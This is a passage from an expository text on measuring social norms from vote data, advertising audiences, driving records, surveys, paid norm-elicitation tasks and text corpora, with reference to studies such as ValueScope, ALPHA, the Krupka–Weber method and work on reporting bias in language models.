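On Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion communities, readers can vote each comment up or down, and these votes are easier to interpret than replies. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 communities, on subjects including politics, science and finance, and used the votes to estimate what each community approves of. It adapted the return potential model described earlier, which plots approval against possible actions.

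Comparing the votes on existing comments would not be enough. Comments in r/askscience are mostly serious, while those in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it, are mostly sarcastic, so each community offers few examples of the other style. The comments also differ in subject and timing. Park and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They trained small models to score comments on qualities such as politeness, formality and sarcasm, using comparisons made by GPT-4.
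2. They had a language model rewrite each comment in up to five versions that differed in only one quality, and discarded about a third of the results as unsuitable.
3. For each community, they trained another model to predict a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes from its text, the title of the post and the time.
4. They compared the predicted votes for the original and the rewritten comment.

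In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted score from 2 to 5, and they attribute the difference to formality.

The results broadly fit what outsiders would expect. Communities about politics were nearly indifferent between formal and neutral comments but disliked very casual ones. All the communities preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, and this preference was stronger in r/askscience than in the community that parodies it.

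Unlike a count of members' comments, this method can estimate approval for things that members rarely do. However, the estimates depend on a prediction model, which identified the higher-scoring of two real comments 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model may do worse on a polite version of a comment in a community where almost nobody is polite, because it was trained on few such comments.

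Vote data also has gaps. Reddit does not publish who voted, many readers never vote, and visitors can vote as well as regular members. A person may upvote a comment because it is funny, because it is correct or because they agree with it. Early votes can make a comment more visible, which brings it more votes.

Subtracting downvotes from upvotes hides disagreement, as the average ratings in Jackson's curves can. A comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes has the same score as one with ten upvotes and no downvotes. Park and colleagues also excluded deleted comments, including some that people objected to most. They acknowledge leaving out moderators, who impose some of the strongest sanctions in these communities. The votes are therefore most informative about differences among comments that were acceptable enough to stay up.

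### Learning opinions from advertisements

Some researchers argue that a system can learn what people think from conduct alone. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ALPHA50M dataset, built from about 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. Meta publishes a breakdown of each advertisement's audience by age, gender and US state. The researchers adjusted these figures for the size of each group and treated the result as a sign of who was most interested. They turned the data into 50 million training examples, with tasks such as predicting the most receptive audience for an advertisement or rewriting it for a different audience.

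They then tested the trained models on opinion surveys. On more than 14,000 questions from the Pew Research Center, the models' answers matched the American public's more closely than those of the corresponding Llama chat models. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 4.6 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. For the smallest model, the paper's text gives a gain of 2.25 points, but its table shows 1.54. On surveys newer than the original models' training data, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

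These gains do not show that the models learned norms. One reason is that the data only partly record what users did. An advertisement reaches young women in Texas because the advertiser targeted them, because Meta's software predicted they would respond, or because they had already responded. Adjusting for population does not remove these effects. The dataset therefore mixes users' interests with advertisers' guesses about them, and a model could learn which opinions marketers associate with which groups.

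The surveys mostly ask about private opinions, such as whether abortion should be legal, rather than what people demand of one another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that groups with similar advertising audiences have similar opinions, with a correlation of 0.87 between regions and 0.65 between groups defined by age and gender. But two states can have similar advertising audiences and similar opinions even if people in each regularly act against their own opinions.

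Another test, which comes closer to norms, uses statements about customs that American and Indian annotators had judged from within their own cultures. The largest model improved from 69.7 to 73.9 on the American judgements and from 68.9 to 73.7 on the Indian ones, although all the advertisements were aimed at the United States. This is some evidence that the models got better at recognising customs. But the training also included ordinary chatbot conversations and a second behavioural dataset, so the advertisements may not account for all of the improvement. Training a model on the same advertisements with the audiences shuffled at random would show how much the behavioural part contributes.

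### Driving as people drive

Driving is a good test of what can be learned from logs, because there are sensor records of what drivers do, written laws, and surveys of what drivers approve of. Some real roads resemble the invented one described earlier, where most drivers went faster than most of the community accepted.

In 2023, the UK Department for Transport's roadside counters recorded about 45% of cars exceeding the speed limit on motorways and a similar share on roads with a 30 mph limit, but only about 10% on single-carriageway roads with the national speed limit. The department uses sites where traffic flows freely, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, so its figures describe the speeds drivers choose when little constrains them. A van that copied those speeds in heavy traffic or beside a camera would be copying what drivers do in different conditions.

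Crash records are also official, but they don't measure what share of drivers speed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026) reports that speeding contributes to nearly 30% of road deaths in the United States, but this figure covers only trips on which someone died.

The main American source on approval is a yearly survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity funded largely by motoring clubs. Its *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026) covers 2,699 drivers. Roughly half said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past 30 days, although 62% thought a driver who did so would be caught. The survey measures social disapproval by asking drivers whether people important to them would disapprove, and speeding attracted the least disapproval of the risky behaviours it covered. Only 47% supported using cameras to fine drivers who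 go more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets.

An earlier edition asked more directly what drivers found acceptable. Claims Journal (2015) reported that 44% of drivers admitted going at least 10 mph over the limit on a residential street in the past month, and 65% called this completely unacceptable. For running red lights, the figures were 36% and 73%. Both pairs add up to 109%, so at least 9% of drivers admitted doing what they called completely unacceptable. The overlap could be much larger. Because the figures are self-reported, social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, may lower the first figure in each pair and raise the second.

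A designer can't simply combine the survey and sensor figures, because a driver who sped once in 30 days counts the same in the survey as one who speeds every morning, whereas a roadside counter records the second driver far more often. The surveys also show that approval differs from the law. Most drivers condemn clear speeding on residential streets, so a van guided by approval would drive much as the law requires there. On freeways, where disapproval seems weaker, it might well go slightly over the limit.

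Tesla built a common driving habit, the rolling stop, into its "Full Self-Driving" software, which a human driver has to supervise. A version released to some owners in October 2020 could pass stop signs without stopping. According to the recall report that Tesla filed in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the car could do this only at 5.6 mph or less, at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility also had to be good, and the car must have detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

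Many drivers also roll through stop signs in those conditions, and probably regard it as harmless. But after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected cars. The reason given in the report is that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that there had been no safety issue. Nobody can calculate the crash rate without knowing how many rolling stops the cars had made. But the outcome did not depend on the crash rate, because the law requires a full stop regardless of how safe rolling stops have been.

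Companies and regulators were still arguing about this in 2025. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The same month, Tesla released a driving mode called "Mad Max" that drives faster than its other modes. NHTSA asked the company for information and said that the person behind the wheel remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. Robotaxis have nobody behind the wheel, so a California law passed in 2024 lets the police, from July 2026, send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Developers could learn directly from these notices, which will form a log of sanctions against machines.

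Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has moved somewhat towards driving as people do. Late in 2025, one of its product directors told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars more assertive, which was necessary to expand on San Francisco's busy streets. The earlier argument from predictability supports this change, since an unusually hesitant car is hard to anticipate.

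An experiment in a simplified setting offers some evidence for it. For *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues had 96 people play a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross a junction first without colliding. They argue that demonstrations alone cannot fully reveal the norms behind such encounters, so they compared successful and unsuccessful ones among 3,456 recorded games. They found that in successful encounters, the players could tell early who would go first, one claimed priority while the other yielded, and both took account of who had the better position. A language model that followed these principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy when playing with people, and 43% more than people playing with each other.

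The principles came from the same log that supposedly could not reveal them, after the researchers added a score for each outcome to separate the encounters worth copying from the rest. They chose the scoring rule themselves, with a bonus for crossing first and penalties for collisions, so the principles describe what earns points in this game, not whether pedestrians would approve of a car that drove this way.

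Regulators also do not treat outperforming human drivers as sufficient. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Its chief safety officer said that the cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but that the company still had to recognise when their behaviour should be better. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said its car had braked to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. That question includes how fast the car should have been going before the child appeared, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only the reaction afterwards.

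Waymo's comparison uses a fully attentive driver rather than an average one, and British law sets a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To build such a reference from driving logs, a company would have to decide which recorded drivers were careful and competent. On a motorway where nearly half the cars exceed the 70 mph limit, it would need more than speed readings to decide whether someone driving at 75 qualifies.

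## What surveys and norm-elicitation tasks record

Logs record approval only where people react to one another, so researchers who want to know what a community approves of usually survey its members. They can also ask members about their own behaviour, or about what other people do and think, and a small change of wording can turn one kind of question into another.

### Four questions and four references

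Suppose the company that owns the delivery robot surveys local residents about crossing on red when no car is coming. It could ask them what they do, what they think is right, what others do, or what others think is right. The answers below are invented. The last column gives the share of red lights at which the robot would cross if the company used each answer as its reference. For the two questions about what is right, the robot's probability of crossing is the share of people who don't call crossing wrong.

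| Question | Answer | Robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Did you cross the last time this happened? | 55% say yes | 55% |
| Is it wrong to cross? | 80% say yes | 20% |
| How many people out of 100 cross? | 75 on average | 75% |
| How many people out of 100 think it is wrong? | 60 on average | 40% |

The same residents gave all four answers, yet the robot would cross at between a fifth and three-quarters of red lights, depending on which answer it followed. A camera at this crossing would show that people cross on red 70% of the time.

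The question about the respondent's own last crossing is meant to measure the descriptive norm. The question about whether crossing is wrong collects private opinions, which together make up the injunctive norm unless people enforce rules they do not personally agree with. The other two questions measure what respondents believe the two norms are.

People's guesses about others are sometimes better evidence of behaviour than their accounts of themselves. In the table, the guesses come closer to the camera's figure, since nobody looks bad by saying that other people cross. Similarly, in 2018 the psychologist Mirta Galesic and colleagues reported that asking people how their friends and acquaintances would vote improved predictions of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections. This may be partly because each respondent also supplies information about people the pollsters never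 reached.

An interviewer can easily ask one of these questions while meaning to ask another. Suppose a resident sees no harm in crossing on red but knows that her neighbours mind. If asked "Is it all right to cross here on red?", she may well say yes. If asked "Is it all right around here to cross on red?", she will probably say no, because the question is now about her neighbours. Her opinion has not changed, but the first answer reports what she thinks is right and the second reports what she believes others think is right. If a dataset keeps the answers but not the exact wording of the questions, its users cannot tell which of these an answer reports.

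### Why surveys lean towards approval

Social desirability bias leads people to over-report approved behaviour and under-report disapproved behaviour, and it may have led drivers to understate how often they speed. Surveys of conduct therefore tend to make a community's behaviour look closer to its own standards than it is.

Church attendance is one of the clearest measured cases of overreporting in surveys. For decades, about 40% of Americans told pollsters that they had been to a religious service in the past week. In 1993, the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared such claims with counts of people in church. In one Ohio county, about 36% of Protestants said they had attended, but the counts implied that only about 20% had. Even if everyone who attended said so, about one in five of those who didn't attend must have said they had.

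People might also have misremembered, or counted an ordinary week as the past week. Later work by Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson (1998) gives more direct evidence that people wanted to look good. They compared the usual question, which an interviewer asks aloud, with a form that people filled in without an interviewer and a diary in which people listed everything they had done that day, which researchers checked for a service. The form and the diary each reduced claims of weekly attendance by about a third. A diary also helps memory, but a form does not, so forgetting does not easily explain the drop with the form. The usual question apparently led some people to say what a good churchgoer does instead of what they had done.

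Faulty recall is a more general problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both asked people how much they used digital media and logged their actual use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. The reports were also rarely accurate. Parry and colleagues explain that frequent, routine behaviour is hard to recall as separate events, so a self-report records what people believe they do.

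This finding measures error and does not by itself show a lean towards approval. The correlation would be 1 if everyone under-reported their use by exactly an hour, and it could be low if people made large errors in both directions with no lean at all. Many people may also have no view about how many hours of media use is respectable. The church counts are better evidence of a lean because they show the direction of the errors, and most respondents approved of going to church. People who can't remember a particular week probably add to that lean by reporting what they usually intend to do.

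Answers to hypothetical questions are biased in the same direction because respondents don't have to act on them. In 2005, the economist James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they paid when the money was real. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and in some studies it was much higher. Similarly, someone can say she would wait a minute at an empty crossing without having to wait, so her answer is reasonable evidence that she thinks waiting is right but weaker evidence that she would do it.

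However, a designer can't treat inflated reports of conduct as a measure of approval. If 20% of people attend church, 36% say they do and 70% think one ought to, the 36% measures neither what people do nor what they approve of. People also exaggerate some behaviours more than others, so no single correction recovers the true rate for all of them.

Social desirability bias pulls people's reports of what they do, and of what they think is right, towards what they believe others approve of. For example, a respondent who thinks that crossing on red is harmless may tell an interviewer that it is wrong because she expects the interviewer to think so. Anonymous forms help reduce this bias, but they don't address the sampling problems that Rodemann and colleagues list.

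### When most people misjudge what most people think

*Social norms as an interactive process* (Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt, 2024) gives the standard example of pluralistic ignorance, in which college students believe that most other students want to drink heavily when only a few do.

The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions with others from the same area. They asked the men privately whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% did. When the men guessed how many others in their session agreed, the average guess was 63%, and about three-quarters guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure and offered all of them a choice between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching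 service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the job service, compared with 23% of those who had not.

This kind of error directly distorts a reference built from what people think others approve of. An AI system that learned from the men's guesses would estimate that 37% of their peers opposed women working, when only 13% did. Before the correction, some men also passed up the job service because of what they thought other men believed, so a reference built from application records would have reflected the same misperception. Sanctions can have this problem too, since people may enforce a rule that they wrongly believe others hold. The men's private answers are the least affected, provided that they felt free to be honest.

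Private answers are a less useful benchmark when the question is about conduct. *The role of social norms in the fight against climate change* (2022), a report from the German economics institute briq, describes a representative survey of 2,002 people. On average, respondents guessed that 59% of Germans try to fight global warming, about 12 percentage points too low, and nearly 70% underestimated the true share. *Misperceived social norms and willingness to act against climate change*, by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, surveyed American adults and likewise found that they greatly underestimated how common climate-friendly behaviours and norms were.

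But the "true" share in the German survey is the share who said they try themselves. If social desirability bias inflated those answers, some of the 12-point gap comes from people overstating their own efforts rather than underestimating other people's. Meter readings or travel records could separate the two explanations. The Saudi result is less open to this objection, because many men acted on the corrected figure by giving up a gift card.

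A system that allows for conformity when it interprets what people do may still be prone to pluralistic ignorance. Chen and colleagues simulated 50 artificial agents, each with its own drinking preference. Each agent's actions mixed that preference with what it thought the norm was, and each guessed the others' preferences from their actions. In some simulations the agents took every action at face value, and in others they allowed for conformity. The agents that allowed for conformity had the right model of behaviour, but they guessed less accurately than the others when conformity was moderate or strong. They didn't know what others thought the norm was, so they assumed that everyone shared their own view of it, and small early errors reinforced themselves.

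The result depends on that assumption, which a designer could avoid by asking people directly what they think the norm is. Still, it is a reason not to infer private approval from conduct alone. Correcting for conformity requires separately measuring what people believe others want.

### Paying people to agree about what is appropriate

Economists have a standard way to measure the norms that people believe others hold. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, introduced it, and it works as follows:

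1. Respondents read about a situation in which someone has to choose between several actions.
2. They rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate".
3. The researchers pick one of the actions at random and pay a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating.
4. They convert the ratings to numbers, usually −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

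The result is a curve of approval over actions, much like Jackson's, except that respondents are paid for matching the rating most others give. A respondent who privately thinks it is fine to keep all the money in a dictator game must still give the rating she expects from most others to earn the bonus. The task therefore measures what people believe others consider appropriate or, more exactly, what they expect others to say when everyone is trying to match.

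The payment removes much of the reason to give a flattering answer. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (2014), Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton also found that the norms were stable across people in the role of the giver, the receiver and an uninvolved third party. If people had skewed their ratings to suit themselves, givers would have rated selfish splits more favourably. Krupka and Weber found that the ratings, together with people's interest in money, predicted how sharing changed between versions of the dictator game, so the task measures something that influences behaviour.

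Norm-elicitation tasks can hide disagreement, which is their main weakness for building a reference distribution. Suppose 55% of a community privately think an act is somewhat inappropriate, 45% think it somewhat appropriate, and everyone knows this. Anyone who wants the bonus for matching the most common answer will choose "somewhat inappropriate", including the 45%. The results will then show near-unanimity in a community that is almost evenly split. A designer who needs to know how opinion is divided should also ask people for their private views.

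The task also reproduces pluralistic ignorance. If the Saudi men had rated how appropriate it is for a wife to work, each would have earned the bonus by matching other men who also guessed too low. The payment rule also doesn't require the common answer to be about approval, so respondents could agree on a rating because the act is common or because one option on the scale stands out.

The group that respondents have to match determines whose norm the task measures. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), people born inside and outside the United States rated tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. Some had to match the ratings of a random participant from their university, and others had to match those of a participant from a group defined by place of birth. An immigrant can know two sets of norms and report either, so a dataset of ratings needs to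 record which group the respondents were trying to match.

### Different norms for machines

The surveys so far asked about human behaviour. People may expect something different from a machine, in which case even a perfect record of what they approve of in one another would be the wrong standard for it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether expectations differ in two experiments, using the Krupka–Weber task and representative samples recruited online.

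The first experiment took place in the United Kingdom in September 2025, and the analysis covered 1,153 people. They rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game, from giving nothing to giving everything. Half read that a person made the decision, and the other half read that the person had delegated it to a large language model.

Both groups rated an equal split highest. However, respondents rated eight of the 11 splits, from giving £0 to giving £7, as less appropriate when a model chose them, by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop was larger for splits that favoured the giver than for those that favoured the receiver. Nearly twice as many people gave their top rating to handing over the full £10 when the giver was a model.

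The second experiment, run in the United States in October 2025, used an ultimatum game, and its analysis included 1,505 people. In the game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Respondents rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer. For one group of respondents both players were people, for another a model made the offer, and for the third a model decided whether to accept.

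When a model decided whether to accept an offer, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for a person. When a model made the offer instead of a person, respondents rated rejecting generous offers, those of $6 or more, as more appropriate by 0.12 to 0.17. Their ratings for low offers did not differ significantly. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't mind machines enforcing fairness, but want a machine that divides money to be neither mean to the other side nor too generous with the money of the person it represents.

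The change for generous offers is modest. The fitted average rating for rejecting $8 rose from about −0.56 to −0.41, so most people still regarded the rejection as inappropriate. The experiment found no significant difference for a model that accepts or rejects, but it could have missed a small one, so the result doesn't prove that people apply identical norms.

The British result may have a simpler explanation. In the version with a model, respondents read that the model received the £10 and saw options such as "LLM A gets £10, Participant B gets £0". They were not told that money the model kept would go to the person it was acting for. A machine has no use for £5, so respondents who took the wording literally had good reason to think the model should give more away. That would explain the lower rating of even the equal split and the popularity of giving everything.

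Both experiments also compared a model acting for someone else with a person acting for themselves. People may hold anyone who handles another person's money to a different standard, as they do with solicitors and trustees. Adding a group in which the first player delegates to another human would separate the effect of delegation from the effect of using a machine. If delegation explains most of the difference, what people approve of in human agents would still be a good reference for an AI agent, but what they approve of in people managing their own affairs would not.

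How much this matters for a designer depends on how the system uses the curve. A system that always takes the most approved action would split the money equally under either set of ratings. A system that accepts any action with a positive average rating would behave differently depending on which set it used. Giving £4 out of £10 has a fitted rating of about 0.18 when a person does it and −0.03 when a model does, which puts it just inside Jackson's range of tolerable behaviour for a person and just outside it for a model. If such a system learned from ratings of people's actions, it would still offer £4.

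In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years and consider seven relationships, such as teacher and student or close friends, rating how each party should behave. Some participants rated relationships between two humans, and others rated relationships between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and romance to relationships with an AI, even where they strongly endorsed them between humans. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, so that a human student, for instance, would have as much authority as an AI teacher.

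Some norms were the same for humans and machines. Respondents thought romantic behaviour between teacher and student inappropriate whether or not the teacher was a machine. But the norms didn't match entirely or differ entirely for any relationship or type of norm, so a designer can't apply one general correction to human norms and has to ask about the particular role.

Few people have had a superintelligent teacher or paid an AI system to negotiate for them, so answers about how machines should behave in these roles are guesses, and may change as people gain experience. For now, a designer has to choose between relying on these guesses and using people's judgements of human behaviour, which rest on much more practice but concern a different kind of agent.

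### Two references built from respondents

Researchers have compared language models with reference distributions built from survey answers. The meaning of such a comparison depends on which question the respondents answered.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether models can reproduce the distribution of a group's answers. Two of their three datasets come from opinion surveys, including those of the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey. These mainly record respondents' own opinions, on subjects from science to personal relationships. Some answers bear on injunctive norms, because what a community approves of depends partly on its members' opinions about how people should treat each other. Many others, such as opinions about policy, are not about how people treat each other. Meister and colleagues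 acknowledge that social desirability bias may affect the answers.

The third dataset records how likely 346 people said they were to read each of a selection of books after seeing a summary. The answers are forecasts of the respondents' own conduct, which they did not have to act on. A log of what the same people later read would be a conduct-based reference, and would probably show fewer books.

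To compare a model with a group, Meister and colleagues used the total variation distance,

½ Σ |share of the group − share given by the model|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers to a question. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions identical. They obtained each model's distribution in three ways: by reading off the probabilities that it assigned to the answers, by having it write a sequence of 30 sample answers, and by asking it to state the percentages.

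GPT-4 did best when it stated percentages, with an average distance of 0.229 across the datasets, compared with 0.278 when it wrote sample answers and 0.550 when the researchers used its probabilities. The probabilities did worse than giving every answer equal weight, which would have scored 0.363 with no information about the group. Meister and colleagues found the same weakness with a biased coin. The probabilities the model assigned to heads and tails were far off even when the prompt gave the chance of heads.

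A model can therefore describe a community's opinions fairly well without producing answers in those proportions. For developers who want a system to sample from such a reference, Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state the percentages and a separate program make the random draw. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have smaller errors.

The stated percentages are also only the model's estimate of what people think, like a respondent's guess about others. Meister and colleagues had people make the same guesses for the American opinion questions and the books, and their average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues do not find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor at judging the opinions of the other political party and nobody would run a social survey by asking participants to guess. The models made similar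 errors. When they imitated Democrats, they answered "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

The other reference concerns choices between actions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started from personality questionnaires, with items such as "I am quick to express an opinion". They used a language model to turn the items into requests for advice, each with two possible actions. People checked that these dilemmas made sense, and the final set contained 2,262. Ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, then judged each dilemma.

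Taubenfeld and colleagues say they aim to test whether models are "aligned with human behavior", but their instructions asked raters which action they thought was "overall preferable". The raters were judging what is right or wise for someone else to do, so the data record approval rather than conduct. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user has not yet checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters preferred waiting. Flash sales exist because many people in that position buy, so purchase records might show a very different distribution. Grok 4 recommended booking at once, which contradicts the raters' preference but might be close to what many customers do.

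Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times. When the ten raters were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so a user who switched to another assistant would usually get the same advice. When eight of the ten raters agreed, even the strongest models recommended the opposite action in roughly 15–20% of cases, and smaller models did so much more often.

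The models' answers were uniform partly because the prompt required them to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. This requirement was added because the models otherwise mostly said that both actions were possible. Raters could choose "about the same" but did so only 7% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned that a system with millions of users pushes all of them in one direction on questions where people disagree. They do not claim that an assistant should give advice in the same proportions as the public.

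Ten raters are also too few to measure a community's approval of an action in any single dilemma. If 60% of the public prefer an action, at least eight out of ten randomly chosen raters will prefer it about one time in six. The public is therefore divided on some of the dilemmas where raters appear to agree strongly, and a model that departs from the raters there may not be breaking a clear norm. This is less of a problem for the result on unanimous dilemmas and for the general finding about uniformity, which is based on more than two thousand dilemmas.

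## What text corpora record

Survey respondents answer a researcher's questions, but people write most text for their own reasons. A corpus, or large collection of text, contains instructions, praise, blame, confessions, fiction and reports of what people did. The proportions of these vary with genre and determine whether the corpus leans towards descriptive or injunctive norms.

### One habit in three genres

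News archives record conduct selectively, because reporters choose acts that readers will find interesting. A late dinner guest, for example, appears only if the guest or the consequences are important, as when a president keeps a king waiting for forty minutes. The thousands of guests who arrived on time, or ten minutes late, are missing.

An etiquette guide might include the rule that guests should arrive within fifteen minutes of the time on the invitation and apologise if they don't. This is an injunctive norm, or at least one author's version of it. It doesn't show how many guests comply. The rule may even be evidence that many don't, since authors rarely forbid what nobody does.

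On an advice forum, a host might write that her sister came two hours late and ask whether it was rude to start without her. Her post describes what people did, from her point of view, and the replies express approval and disapproval. A model trained on the whole page learns from both, with no labels to distinguish them.

Confessions report conduct, but people confess to what they are ashamed of, so disapproval determines which acts they mention. Novelists invent acts to serve a plot, and a guest in a crime novel may be late only so that he is absent during the murder. Counting late guests in novels therefore measures neither the descriptive nor the injunctive norm, although other characters' reactions can still show what the novelist considers rude.

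### The ordinary goes unwritten

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. To show how large it can be, Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | hugged | 610,040 |
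| inhaled | 984,613 | exhaled | 168,985 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |

People exhale as often as they inhale, so the ratio of nearly six to one must come from how they write. If the counts for lateness reflected conduct, people would be late 94% of the time. Some of those phrases may be about the hour, as in "it was late", but a program that extracts claims about people from text found an even wider gap, with 31,168 instances of a person being late and 14 of a person being on time.

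According to Gordon and Van Durme, how often people write about an event can differ from how often it happens, because they leave out what their readers already know and write about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed more than 1,000 times as often as aeroplanes, but the web text they examined mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

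When people write about one act more readily than another, the rarer act can appear more common in text. Suppose guests are late for 2,000 of 10,000 dinners, and someone writes about one in 50 late arrivals but only one in 1,000 punctual ones. That produces 40 mentions of lateness and 8 of punctuality, so lateness makes up 83% of the mentions but only 20% of the arrivals.

Reporting bias makes a reference built from text less accurate about what people do, without bringing it closer to what they approve of. People write about murder often partly because they find it so terrible, so a reference built from raw counts would give too much weight to an act that almost everyone condemns. Writers often over-report such acts, although survey respondents tend to under-report them.

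### Whether language models recover the ordinary

A language model combines information from many contexts, so it might learn that people breathe even though few writers mention it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this by comparing the scores that three early models gave to human actions with how often Americans perform them. The models matched the real frequencies less closely than simple phrase counts did, with a divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the counts. They estimated some common actions well, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare ones, and BERT's most likely completion of "The person is" was "killed".

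Larger models did better on a different kind of question, the typical colours of objects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because writers see no need to mention that a banana is yellow. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. The largest, PaLM-540B, named the most typical colour 64.9% of the time after seeing five examples, compared with 36.3% for phrase counts from the books. For objects with only one typical colour, its accuracy was about 81%.

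However, their prompt was about the colour of "most" bananas. A model can answer that question correctly and still write about green bananas when it continues a story, because that is how people write. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point with a coin toss, explaining that a model's probability for a sentence reporting heads matches the chance of heads only if writers always report how the coin landed. If people mostly write about surprising outcomes, a model that predicts their writing perfectly will give the wrong odds for the coin.

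Text probabilities still contain some information about what is likely. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) gave five models descriptions of events such as washing your hair with shampoo, with detergent or with a rainbow. The probabilities the models assigned to the descriptions predicted how likely people thought the events were. But ranking shampoo above a rainbow is easier than estimating how often guests are late, since lateness and punctuality are both normal. The participants' ratings also reflect beliefs about likelihood, which may differ from actual frequencies.

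More data of the same kind may not teach models what people usually leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. People caption a photograph "at the game today!" and don't count the 37 people in it. Only an estimated 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, described where one thing was in relation to another. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not produce the missing skills, such as counting. But when instructions asked for more detail, annotators mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often for the same photographs.

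People who have to rely on what others say can pick up the same bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflect the poor information about colour in what sighted people say.

Of these studies, only Shwartz and Choi's compares models with measured rates of human acts, and its models date from 2019 or earlier. Current models probably contain much more information about ordinary life, but none of these studies settles whether people's ordinary acts appear in the models' output at realistic rates.

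### Words that mark a norm

The wording of some sentences shows which kind of norm they express. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that learns norms from such sentences. It treats a statement of frequency, such as "People often cry at funerals", as evidence of a descriptive norm, and a statement with "should" or "must" as evidence of an injunctive one. "Should not" and "do not" indicate that an act is forbidden, while "can" and "may" indicate that it is optional. A bare command such as "Sit in church" counts as an obligation.

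For each act and place, Olson and Forbus's system stores how common the act is and how permissible it is as separate entries, because people can condemn cheating and still cheat often. Malle, Bello and Scheutz, by contrast, call something a norm only if people both comply with it and demand it.

The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences, half of each kind, which they wrote or simplified from sources such as etiquette books. It recognised all 100. It also correctly found no norm in 131 of 135 other sentences, including "Karli yelled in the library". The test shows that the marks are easy to use when they are present, but the sentences were short and clear, so it does not show how often the marks appear in ordinary writing.

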